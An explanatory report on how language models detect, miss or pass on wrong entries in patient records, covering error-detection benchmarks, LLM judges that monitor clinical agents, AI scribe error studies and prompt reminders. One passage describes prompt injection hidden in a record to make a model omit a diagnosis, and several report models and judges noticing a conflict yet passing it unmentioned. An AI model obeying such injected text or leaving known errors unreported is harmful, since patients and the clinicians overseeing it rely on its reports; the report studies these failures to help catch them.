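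The experiment was reported in a preprint, and it forced the models to choose between two versions, so they couldn't reject both or ask for another source. A guideline that omits a warning may also contain nothing false, which makes it more like a gap in a record than a wrong entry. Models that reasoned before answering did better, averaging 71.2% compared with 57.4% for the rest.

### When to trust a hospital note

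A model is usually right to trust a hospital note more than a forum post. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 statements in hospital notes is false, compared with 1 in 5 in forum posts about health, and that a certain kind of oddity is 50 times as common in false statements as in true ones. In a hospital note, the odds that a statement with this oddity is false are 50 to 999, or about 5%. In a forum post, they are 50 to 4, or about 93%. With these invented rates, a reader could reasonably accept a claim in a hospital note and doubt the same claim in a forum post. A lower acceptance rate for Reddit myths is therefore not a fault in itself. To judge whether a model trusts discharge notes too much, researchers would also need to count how often it objects to unaltered notes.

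A reader has less reason to trust a claim they can check independently. A doctor's note is good evidence of what the patient reported or what the examination found, because the doctor was there. It is much weaker evidence that cold milk treats a bleeding gullet, since a model can compare that advice with what it has learned about the condition.

Clinical wording is also useful only if it indicates where a statement came from. Copied text and examinations invented by AI scribes have the same professional style as real findings. Information about who entered a statement, when, and whether it was copied would give a model better grounds for trusting it than its style does, but the text version of a record often leaves that information out.

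Trusting the source can't resolve a contradiction within the record either, because the man's other kidney results come from the same hospital as the 9.4 and deserve equal trust.

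## Finding errors on request and mentioning them unasked

A doctor could ask a model whether anything in the man's chart looks wrong, or could ask only for a dose and rely on the model to mention the creatinine of 9.4. Finding an error on request and mentioning it unasked are different abilities. Studies of error detection usually test only one, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

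To mention an error during another task, a model has to compare the entry with the ones it conflicts with, recognise the conflict, and report it. A request to look for errors prompts both the comparison and the reporting, so recognition is the main difficulty left. In an invented example, a model finds 90 of 100 planted errors when a user asks for a check, but mentions only 30 of those when the user asks for doses. Of the 70 errors it doesn't mention, only 10 are beyond its knowledge or reasoning. It could have recognised the other 60, but it either didn't look closely enough or left them out of its answer.

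A model could also score 100% on either test by flagging every entry as wrong. Detection rates therefore mean little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct entries that the model flags.

### One error in a clinical note

MEDEC, a benchmark from a 2024 research competition, tests whether models can find an error on request. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 3,848 clinical texts, of which 488 come from de-identified clinical notes and the rest from scenarios in the style of medical board exams. Annotators with clinical training wrote one error into 54% of the texts. A model has to decide whether a text contains an error, pick out the wrong sentence and correct it. The errors are wrong diagnoses, management plans, treatments, drugs or infecting organisms. In one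 example, a doctor feels a double heartbeat on the patient's chest and diagnoses aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, when the finding points to a thickened heart muscle. MEDEC therefore tests medical judgement more than data entry, and it has no category for mistyped laboratory values.

In the benchmark's original evaluation, leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified about 70% of the texts as having an error or not. Ahmed and colleagues then tested nine models on 925 of the texts, 475 of them with an error, and varied the prompt. With instructions alone, GPT-4.1 classified 68.1% of the texts correctly. Adding ten solved examples chosen at random raised this to 71.2%, and using ten that resembled the text being checked raised it to 72.9%. GPT-5 did best, with 74.1%. Two doctors who had reviewed part of the same test set for an earlier study scored 79.6%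 and 71.6%. On the texts both had read, they agreed only 69% of the time on whether there was an error.

The similar accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 hides very different behaviour. The false-alarm rates for GPT-5 in this table follow from its published accuracy and detection rates:

| Model and examples in the prompt | Texts with an error that it flagged | Error-free texts that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
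| GPT-4.1, random examples | 67% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1, similar examples | 67% | 21% |
| GPT-5, random examples | 96% | 55% |
| GPT-5, similar examples | 95% | 48% |

GPT-5 missed very few errors, but it also flagged about half of the correct texts. With similar examples, the gap between the two columns is 47 percentage points for GPT-5 and 46 for GPT-4.1. So GPT-5 was hardly better at telling wrong texts from correct ones, and mainly flagged texts much more often. If 1 note in 20 contained an error of this kind (a hypothetical rate), about 9% of GPT-5's flags would be right, compared with 14% of GPT-4.1's.

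The models did well when a single sentence contained both the error and the evidence against it. They more often missed errors that required connecting several sentences, such as a management plan that didn't fit earlier blood results. With similar examples, GPT-4.1 flagged 83% of the treatment errors but only 61% of the management errors. Many of the false alarms concerned routine statements, for instance that a patient had started lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The creatinine of 9.4 would probably be one of the harder cases, because the evidence against it is in earlier readings and other tests.

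One further experiment comes close to separating a model's ability to find an error from its decision to report one. Ahmed and colleagues reran GPT-4.1 on only the 475 texts known to contain an error, so it no longer had to judge whether there was one. It identified the right sentence in 375 of them, compared with 296 in the ordinary test, where it also had to make that judgement. A few of the extra 79 may be lucky guesses, since the model had to name a sentence each time. The rest are errors that the model could locate but had passed over, even though the test was entirely about errors. A model asked for a dose has even less reason to suspect one.

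### Auditing a hospital database

HealthAgentBench gives the current models a harder test of this ability. They work as agents, which means they can run commands and database queries on their own. Liu and colleagues used a program to plant errors in a public sample of hospital data, which has eight tables and more than 800,000 rows in all. The full set of 69 errors has 30 impossible values, 32 inconsistencies and 7 demographic conflicts. The impossible values include shifted decimal points and confused units, so the test covers errors like the one in the man's creatinine.

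An agent has up to an hour to submit a list of the rows it considers wrong. It passes only if it lists every planted error and at least a tenth of the rows it lists are wrong, which is a lenient threshold. The eight tasks use four sets of errors, each in two versions. In one version, the instructions name the kind of error to look for, and in the other they ask only for a general check.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed four of the eight tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol passed three each, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 passed two each, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed one. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so a difference of one or two passes could easily be chance. The scores also combine the versions with and without the hint, so they don't show how much the hint helped.

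The pass rates understate how well the agents recognise errors. On the task with all 69 errors and a hint, Sonnet 5.5 failed even though it found 58 of them and about 80% of the 123 rows it submitted contained errors. Ten of the 11 errors it missed were shifted decimal points in prescriptions. It had checked other data for implausible measurements and wrong units, so it probably could have recognised these too if it had checked the prescriptions as systematically. Opus 5.5 found all 69 errors on the same task. It compared each prescribed dose with the product's strength, and about 79% of the 156 rows it submitted contained errors.

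This suggests that a strong agent can miss a decimal error because it never makes the relevant comparison, even when its only task is to find errors. An agent asked for a dose would normally open fewer tables and make fewer comparisons. But the audit is also easier than reading a chart in some ways, because a program planted the errors in labelled fields by fixed rules, and general searches for extreme values, mismatched units and duplicate rows can find many of them without much clinical judgement.

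HealthAgentBench also includes ten tasks in which an agent corrects a draft report on a chest X-ray, using the images and any earlier reports. Liu and colleagues changed details in the drafts, such as the side of the body, the severity of a finding or whether it was present. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did best, each producing a report without significant errors in six cases. The agents were told that a junior radiologist had written the draft and were asked to review it, so here too they had a reason to doubt it.

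### Models that check other models

Developers increasingly use a second model, called a judge, to check an agent's work. A judge always works on request, since its only task is to look for problems. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six openly available judges with 8 to 120 billion weights. She started with runs in which an agent had correctly completed a task in a simulated record system, such as looking up a potassium result and ordering a replacement dose. She made 416 copies of these runs, each with one fault added. The eight types of fault included acting on the wrong patient, multiplying or dividing a dose by ten, swapping a unit, and skipping a required blood test.

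Her main measure compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct run})$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0. When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they scored about 0 and flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data the record system returned, they scored 0.75 and flagged 6% of the correct runs. The returned data alone added 0.39 to the score. Ghafouri also varied the wording of the judging instructions, including by adding a safety checklist, but this changed the score by at most 0.10.

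The judges recognised most errors in doses, units and patient identity, with scores of 0.83 or more. They had the most trouble when an agent misreported a value, for example by giving a potassium of 4.1 when the record showed 3.1. They scored 0.45 on these errors, even though they were given the record's data. Leaving out the agent's reasoning raised that score by 0.18. Perhaps the reasoning made the false value more convincing, as fluent passages do for false statements about general facts.

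Ghafouri also read the explanations for 40 runs that judges had wrongly passed as safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway, even though its only task was to look for errors. The review was small and exploratory, and the models were fairly small, but the explanations show in plain text that a model can register a conflict without treating it as a reason to object. Researchers otherwise have to infer this from a model's activations.

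Medical training didn't reliably help. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses when it had all the evidence, while the other five judges missed none. False alarms were rare in the test but would be a problem in practice. Ghafouri calculates that if 1 run in 100 had a fault, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right.

These judges checked an agent's actions for errors against the patient record, which they treated as correct. An agent that copied the man's creatinine of 9.4 and calculated a dose from it would match the record at every step. The judge would have no reason to object unless it also checked whether the record was right.

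LLM judges are much worse at finding missing facts than added or altered ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could find errors in the notes that AI scribes draft. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one clean note and one in which a single fact had been removed, added or altered. The judge also received a transcript of the consultation. When a fact had been added or altered, the judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. When a fact had been removed, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

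Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check, whereas a false statement is in the text and can be checked. Rewording the prompt and taking votes among several judgements changed how often a model judge flagged notes, but did not make it good enough at finding omissions to be useful. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Physicians don't seem to have the same weakness, because in an earlier experiment they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

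Judges find errors in the text more easily than omissions, so they should find a wrong entry in a patient record more easily than a missing one that would explain an odd value, such as unrecorded dialysis.

The same study points to a problem with every false-alarm rate based on real notes. Fox and colleagues examined 98 notes from two public collections that pair consultation transcripts with notes written by clinicians, which researchers normally treat as correct. By their count, every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, with averages of 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of the objections that a benchmark counts as false alarms may therefore point to real errors. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this in their audit by giving credit for finding real errors that were already in the hospital data.

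### Traps in the question

The studies so far don't show whether a model raises a problem that nobody has mentioned. *MHB*, the Medical Hallucination Benchmark (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing this because its prompts ask for something other than finding errors. Each of its 4,695 test cases contains a false or misleading element, called a trap. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traps and about four pass-or-fail criteria for each case, and 60 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed them. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the answers.

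Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest hallucination rate, 29.1%, and Qwen3-235B the highest, 59.0%. This rate is the share of criteria a model failed, not the share of its answers that contained invented content. In one case, a man has oesophageal cancer and blood in his urine. The question is what the tumour's "CRHI" would be and how it should guide treatment, but no such index exists. The criteria require the model not to accept the index, not to invent values for it, and to discuss kidney function. A model that rejected the index but did not discuss kidney function would fail one of the three criteria, which would raise its hallucination rate even though it invented nothing.

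In this half of the benchmark, which uses published case reports, Lu and colleagues left the report unchanged and put a false premise in the question. The user is wrong about a correct record, the reverse of the creatinine case, so these results measure how models handle false premises and are weak evidence of how they handle wrong entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 32.3% of the criteria, Claude 4 Sonnet 34.6%, GPT-4.1 53.3% and Qwen 62.4%. The top of the ranking is doubtful because Gemini wrote the questions and DeepSeek, which came third, graded its own answers.

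The other half is closer to the problem of wrong data. Gemini rewrote the earlier turns of a medical conversation, so the misleading content was already in the context when the user asked a final question. In one case the user describes severe chest pain and sweating. In the original, the assistant treats this as a possible heart attack, but in the altered version it blames stress and recommends rest. The user then asks how best to rest. A safe answer has to correct the earlier advice, although the user asked only about resting.

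Claude 4 Sonnet failed 16.5% of the criteria on these conversations, Llama 4 Scout failed 79.3%, and the other models failed between 35.7% and 51.3%. All of them learned to predict text in pretraining, so this alone cannot explain why Llama failed almost five times as many criteria as Claude. Claude also did better than Tsui's experiments would suggest, since the models Tsui tested seldom corrected errors in what appeared to be their own earlier text. But the two tests differ in many ways, and Tsui mostly used smaller models.

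MHB leaves out the errors that a model has the best chance of recognising from the record alone. The physicians checked that each trap was consistent with the text around it, on the grounds that a contradiction would be too easy to detect. By that standard they would have rejected the creatinine of 9.4, which contradicts the man's other results. Every case contains a trap, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also doesn't account for how much harm a failure could do.

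### Treatments and devices that do not exist

The clearest figures on invented terms come from dentistry. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 45 included something that does not exist, such as a brand of bracket, a skull measurement or a treatment protocol. In 20 of the 45, the invented item was the subject of the question. In the other 25, it was a detail in a realistic clinical question, such as one false brand in a list of real ones. Because Allaf and Ozcan had made these items up, they knew that any detailed account of them was unfounded.

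Of the 225 answers to these questions, 175 (78%) expressed no doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed doubt most often, in 42.2% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 70B least often, in 8.9%. When the invented item was a protocol or something else that could change treatment, 57 of 65 answers discussed it at length without expressing doubt. The study's headline finding is that 89.8% of all answers contained a hallucination, but that figure is much less relevant here because it mostly reflects references that the researchers couldn't verify.

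Allaf and Ozcan judged 24.8% of the answers to be potentially harmful when the invention was a detail and 29.0% when it was the subject, so the results don't show that an invented detail is easier to overlook than an invented subject. The comparison is weak, however, because their rules counted an invented protocol as potentially harmful and an invented brand or person as less serious. The rates therefore depend heavily on what they happened to invent for each group.

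The measure of doubt is also rough. A program searched each answer for 36 patterns of cautious wording, so it could have missed a blunt statement that a product doesn't exist, or counted an unrelated caution. In a sample of 50 answers, two human coders agreed on 44. The models had no patient record, no instructions beyond the question and no access to the web. Allaf and Ozcan describe the questions as a stress test and warn against reading the rates as the frequency of errors in ordinary use.

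The results also don't show whether the models failed to recognise the names as unknown or recognised this and answered anyway. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the same models systematically whether each named thing existed.

### The same error under both conditions

None of these studies tests a model on the same wrong entry both when it is asked to check the record and when it is doing another task. Comparing rates across the studies would be misleading because they used different errors, models and scoring. The best evidence of a gap therefore comes from cases in which a model mentioned a problem and then disregarded it. Some of Ghafouri's judges did this, and Sambara and colleagues found that models answered patients' questions despite having noticed problems in the questions.

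Models can also fail to find errors when asked. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, they accepted false recommendations in discharge notes even though the prompt asked them to look for false information.

Some of the evidence also comes from older models. The audit included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but the models in MHB and the orthodontic study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well raise more problems unasked. Being better at recognizing errors would help them do so, but wouldn't by itself make them more likely to look for errors during other work or to report the ones they found.

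HealthAgentBench already contains much of what a direct comparison would need. Besides the audit, it has 51 clinical calculations that use the same public sample of hospital data, without the planted errors. Opus 5.5 got all 51 right. Researchers could put wrong values into some of the rows those calculations depend on, then have one copy of the agent audit the data and another do the calculations.

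They would have to change the answer form, because an agent can submit only a number or "not applicable" for each calculation. An agent that noticed a creatinine of 9.4 would have nowhere to report it. They would also need matching records in which the odd value is real, such as that of a dialysis patient whose creatinine is 9.4. Ghafouri's measure, the share of wrong values the agent flags minus the share of real values it flags, would then apply to both tasks.

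The agent's log would help explain any difference between the two results. It would show whether the agent retrieved the earlier creatinine readings, whether it noted the jump while working, and whether it mentioned the jump in its answer.

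## What happens when the wrong entry reaches a decision

If a model works out a dose from the creatinine of 9.4 without comment, the doctor may still find the answer odd and open the chart. If not, the man gets the wrong treatment, and the error spreads further through his record, because clinicians write down what they decided and why. Wrong entries also harm patients when no language model is involved. Campbell (2025), in *Quarter of patients 'have found errors in their medical records'*, reports on research in England in which some patients had missed tests or treatment because of mistakes in their records, and others had received medication they did not need.

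### From the chart to the dose and back

Suppose the doctor asks a model to summarise the man's hospital stay. The draft gives his latest creatinine as 9.4 mg/dL and adds that this indicates severe kidney impairment. The doctor signs it at the end of a long shift and prescribes a reduced dose. A colleague who receives the summary then adds kidney failure to the man's list of diagnoses. With each step, the error changes form and loses some of the information that would have given it away:

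| Step | Text in the record | Information no longer beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | "Creatinine 9.4 mg/dL" | The laboratory's value of 0.94 |
| Summary | "Creatinine 9.4, severe kidney impairment" | The earlier readings, the normal urea and potassium |
| Prescription | "Dose reduced for kidney function" | The creatinine value |
| Diagnosis list | "Kidney failure" | Who concluded this, and from what |

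A month later, somebody asks a model whether the man can safely have a scan that uses contrast dye, which can be risky for failing kidneys. The software may supply the diagnosis list and the summary but not the old blood tests. The tenfold jump was a good reason to doubt the diagnosis of kidney failure, but nothing the model now receives conflicts with it. The reduced dose even seems to support it, since doctors reduce that drug when kidneys fail.

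Correcting the original entry would not undo this. If somebody changes the 9.4 to 0.94, the summary, the prescription and the diagnosis normally stay as they are, because they are separate text with no link to the reading. A new creatinine of 0.95 might not expose the error either, because the record now mentions kidney problems in three places, which makes the new result look like the mistake.

Digital Narrative Care's *Welcome to the Machine*, an essay rather than a study, uses the term "record hardening" for part of this process. A clinician under pressure signs an AI-written draft, and later readers treat it as the record of what happened.

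### Why repetition looks like confirmation

Several mentions of a diagnosis are strong evidence only if the people who wrote them reached it independently. Suppose a reader of one note thinks the diagnosis has even odds of being true. A clinician who assesses the patient afresh would record it in 90% of cases if it is true and in 10% if it is false. Each fresh assessment that agrees then multiplies the odds by 9, so three of them raise the odds to 729 to 1.

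Now suppose that a share $c$ of later notes carry the diagnosis over without any new assessment. Each further mention then multiplies the odds by only

$$\frac{c + (1-c) \times 0.9}{c + (1-c) \times 0.1}$$

If nine notes in ten carry it over, this comes to 1.09. Three more mentions raise the odds to about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 56%, but a reader who mistakes them for fresh assessments will be almost certain of the diagnosis. These rates are invented, but large-scale copying is real. The Pennsylvania figure is 50.1%, and Fox and colleagues cite an older estimate that 54% to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes is duplicated.

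Language models could make this copying harder to detect. A model usually summarises a note in new sentences, so the same claim can return to the record in different words and look like a second opinion. A search for identical text, like the one Steinkamp and colleagues used, would miss it, and so might a clinician who has learned to skip familiar paragraphs.

The calculation describes an ideal reader, and a model may weigh repetition differently. But the loop probably makes the problem worse, because models accept a false claim more readily when the surrounding text elaborates on it, and the diagnosis and the prescription now elaborate on the wrong entry.

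### Errors in transcription

Some transcription errors are easy to spot and fix. A reader who sees "dicsharge" can work out the intended word because few strings of letters are words. A mistyped number is seldom as easy to notice or correct.

Joshi and colleagues mainly studied errors that are visible in the text. They misspelled words, replaced them with similar-sounding ones, or deleted them, then gave the text to a GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT, an older medical model. The models judged the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by disease, and answered questions about medical notes. In 151 of 270 comparisons with clean text, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell by more than half in 15 comparisons, but 12 of those involved the tweets and none involved the questions about medical notes. Deleting words reduced performance the most.

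Some of the improvements occurred only because of how the answer key labelled the abstracts. It listed an abstract on gallbladder cancer as a digestive disease, but the model had classified it as a tumour. When the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma", the model gave the expected answer, so losing correct information raised its score.

Joshi and colleagues inserted no false values or findings, so their results show how models handle damaged text, not wrong facts. Their main score for the questions about medical notes measured how much wording an answer shared with a reference answer, so a long answer with one wrong number can still score well.

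Errors by AI scribes can be hard to spot because the text is fluent even when it misrepresents the conversation. In their August 2026 census, *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two models then tried to refute each of these against the transcript, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. The share falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded, since a scribe connected to a patient record might have avoided them.

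In one consultation, a patient recalled an HbA1c of about 7.7%, and the scribe wrote 7.0%. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, and it reflects blood sugar over roughly the past three months. Many adults with diabetes aim for about 7%, so a doctor might adjust treatment at 7.7% but not at 7.0%. Both values are ordinary, so a later reader could notice the error only by finding the laboratory result. Another scribe recorded a temperature that a patient had taken at home as an observed reading of 13.7°C, which no patient at a clinic could have.

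The largest group of errors involved drugs and allergies. One scribe wrote nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, in place of the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but a scribe entered a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, so that entry could keep the patient from getting a standard treatment.

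The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the checkers were. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict checkers found errors in 27.8%. A model applying the standard of someone informally reading a note before signing it found errors in 96.5%. The census also had no clinician-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

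The scribes introduced all of these errors. None of the products had access to a patient record, so the census can't show how often a scribe passes on an error already in the record. No clinician signed the notes, so the 31.3% applies to drafts, some of which a doctor would have corrected.

Doctors who use scribes also report frequent errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* is based on an online survey of British general practitioners in August 2025. Of the 141 respondents who used a scribe, 32% found errors often or always, yet 55% rated the output as better than their standard notes. The survey covers only errors that the doctors noticed.

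### Faults in software and filing

A typing slip usually affects a single value, but a software fault can affect every value of the same kind, and the wrong values then agree with one another. Suppose a transfer between two systems stores the man's weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms, so that 72 becomes 159. All his earlier weights change in the same way, so a comparison with them shows nothing unusual. With his true creatinine of 0.94, the Cockcroft-Gault formula now gives

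$$\frac{80 \times 159}{72 \times 0.94} \approx 188 \text{ mL/min}$$

instead of 85, and a model could recommend too high a dose. Some people do weigh 159 kg, so the number is possible. A model would need other information to doubt it, such as his height or an old letter that describes him as slim.

A document filed under the wrong patient can be just as consistent, since everything in it may be true of somebody.

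In a case from London, a false diagnosis passed through several safeguards. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-20s who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, though he had never had diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and together they found AI-written summaries in his record. He later obtained his full record and traced the diagnosis to an entry labelled as the work of Annie, a tool made by Anima Health.

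The entry appeared around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention the tonsillitis. It listed chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and several drugs with doses. It supposedly came from a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". A doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS) said a member of staff had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The doctor called it a one-off human error. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

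The diabetes began as a model's hallucination and became a wrong entry only when a person saved it, so this is not a case of a model relying on a wrong entry. Nolan reports that the screening invitation was presumably based on the summary. The order of events is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

The address alone gave anyone who read the whole entry good reason to doubt it. But Annie suggests diagnosis codes as well as summaries, and a system that invites everyone with a diabetes code uses only the code. A model that later found the invitation in the record might reasonably have taken it as further evidence that the man had diabetes. The nurse ended the process by asking the patient, who knew something that wasn't in the record.

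### Falsified entries

Somebody who falsifies a record usually wants readers to believe it, so they have a reason to choose a value that fits the rest of the chart. A random slip may not fit, as in the creatinine case, where the normal urea and potassium exposed the error. If a false value is well chosen, the other findings are about equally likely whether it is false or true. Comparing it with them then multiplies the odds that it is false by about 1, which leaves those odds almost unchanged.

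Tests with randomly planted errors may therefore overestimate how well a model would detect tampering. Omar and colleagues' experiment with altered guidelines also suggests this, because models were much better at rejecting a version labelled as outdated than one missing a drug warning.

Better evidence of tampering is usually outside the clinical text, and models often don't receive it. For example, an access log may show that someone changed a value long after the appointment, or a repeat test may contradict that value.

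An instruction hidden in the record is a different problem from a falsified value. It is meant to change what the model does, for example by making it leave out a diagnosis, and makes no claim about the patient. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A doctor who saw the instruction would recognise, without knowing anything about kidneys, that it doesn't belong in a clinical note, but a falsified creatinine can mislead doctors as well as models. A model that never obeyed anything written in a record would resist hidden instructions completely, but would still calculate a dose from the falsified value.

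### What clinicians catch

When AI output enters a record, the main safeguard is the clinician who signs it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device. According to Fox and colleagues, British regulators do not class a scribe as a medical device if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, so the exemption depends on that review.

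The review sometimes misses errors. In the study of dictated notes described earlier, 7.8% of notes still had a potentially harmful error after a physician had signed them. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes accounts from patients who noticed scribe errors that a professional had missed. One, who also worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and later found a medical letter saying she had taken the drug.

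Such stories show that errors get past clinicians, but not how often. Healthwatch England collected only 44 stories, from people who chose to write in, and says it is unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do. Patients who never read their notes would not have seen any errors to report.

Clinicians seem much better at judging an error once someone has pointed it out. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians a mix of findings, some accepted and some rejected by the study's strict checkers. One clinician judged 29 of 30 to be real errors, and the other judged all 16 to be. Fox and colleagues note that this may only show that clinicians tend to accept whatever is flagged. Neither clinician had to find an error in an unmarked note, as signing requires.

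Better software might not solve this, because people check less carefully when a tool is usually right. Fox and colleagues report that participants at a workshop held by the British medicines regulator raised this concern about scribes. Suppose a scribe makes an important error in 1 note in 3, and a careful doctor catches 90% of them. About 3.3% of notes then enter the record with an error. If a later version errs in only 1 note in 20, but the doctor checks less carefully and catches only 30% of the errors, the share rises to 3.5%. These invented numbers show why a product's error rate alone is a poor guide to how many errors end up in the record.

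### Evidence from Kenyan clinics

The fullest evidence on how clinicians respond to a model's advice in practice comes from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool built into the clinics' electronic records. When a clinician pressed a button, the tool sent the notes from that visit to GPT-4o and returned feedback on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Trained physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024.

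The researchers found hallucinations in 50 responses (3.4%), counting clinically inaccurate statements as well as fabricated ones. Most of those they could classify were misreadings. In one, the model expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision", when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". In another, it treated a missing finding as normal, stating that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the note did not mention hydration. The notes themselves may have been accurate in these cases.

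The reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%). They judged that clinicians had adopted 25 of these fully and 42 partly, so 67 reached the final notes. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

This second figure mixes the model's own errors with errors it took from the record. When Agweyu and colleagues looked again at the 37 recommendations rated as major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Accepting a flawed plan is similar to accepting a wrong entry, but not quite the same, because a note can accurately record a treatment that the patient should not have.

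The clinicians' initial notes raised safety concerns in 547 visits, including 120 with an incorrect diagnosis, and GPT-4o often flagged the problem. In 118 visits, clinicians who used the tool then made changes to their notes that wholly or partly removed the risk. In another 362, the model gave helpful guidance but the clinician kept the original plan. This shows that GPT-4o could identify many clinical mistakes, but the clinicians had asked it for feedback, so the result is weaker evidence of what it would flag unasked.

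Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Some of this difference could come from clinicians doing nothing, rather than from harmful advice being more persuasive. If a model endorses a mistake that is already in the note and the clinician ignores the model, the mistake stays in the final version and the harmful advice counts as followed. Beneficial advice counts as followed only if the clinician changes something, and clinicians made no changes because of the model in 62% of visits. How much of the difference this explains is uncertain, because the second look covered only the 37 major cases.

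The evaluation would have missed many wrong entries like the one in the creatinine case, because the reviewers judged the notes and the model's responses without examining the patients. If a nurse had mistyped a child's weight as another plausible number, the model could have recommended the right dose for that number, and the reviewers would have had no reason to mark it as harmful. To count such errors, researchers need a second source for the facts, such as the glucose meters' stored readings in the Melbourne study.

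## Ways to make wrong data get flagged

A model may fail to flag the creatinine of 9.4 because it never compared the value with the man's other results, because it lacked the earlier readings or the medical knowledge to detect a conflict, or because it detected the conflict and answered the question anyway. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with the others. There is also less relevant evidence than there appears to be, since most tests of safeguards have measured whether models invent content or follow unsafe orders, and few have used wrong entries.

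### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the instructions that the software sends with every request, telling the model to check the values it relies on and report any that look wrong. This makes commenting on the data part of the request, so it helps when a model notices a problem but would otherwise only answer the question. It doesn't help when the model lacks the knowledge or the readings it needs to notice the problem.

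A study led by Mount Sinai, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, tested similar reminders. According to Market Business News, the researchers gave 20 openly available models 601 prepared cases and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Of these, 501 were variants of 50 templates and 100 came from a hospital database. The reminders encouraged the models to verify a request that conflicted with safety, or refer it to someone else. They reduced the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

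The study tested whether a model would obey an unsafe instruction, not whether it would notice wrong data. The doctor's instruction in the creatinine case is reasonable, so a model that refuses every dangerous order could still calculate a dose from the 9.4. The result does suggest that a few words can change how a model uses knowledge it already has, but about three-fifths of the harmful choices remained. The answers also varied when the researchers ran a case ten times under the same conditions. All ten fell into the same category in only 80.4% of these sets, and some of the other sets included both safe and harmful answers. A hospital that tries a reminder only once on each test case could easily overestimate how well it works.

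A general reminder also leaves the choice of what to compare to the model. A more specific instruction could, for example, tell the model to list each measurement in a formula alongside its previous three values, with dates and related results, before calculating a dose. The model's working would then show 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 9.4 together. Nobody seems to have tested such an instruction on wrong entries, and it would cover only the comparisons its writer thought of.

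Reminders add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but they can make it object without identifying what is wrong, as Llama 3 8B did in Chen and colleagues' tests with illogical drug requests. A reminder may also conflict with an instruction to rely only on the record. Developers could avoid this conflict by forbidding the model to add facts to the record while explicitly allowing it to flag facts that may be wrong.

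### A separate check of the record

Software can also send the record to a model before the clinical question and ask it only to find entries that look wrong. A second request then contains the doctor's question, the record and the list of doubtful entries. The separate first request helps when a model would otherwise not check the record, or would check it but answer only the question. The best agents can find errors well under favourable conditions. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 found all 69 planted errors in one hospital database.

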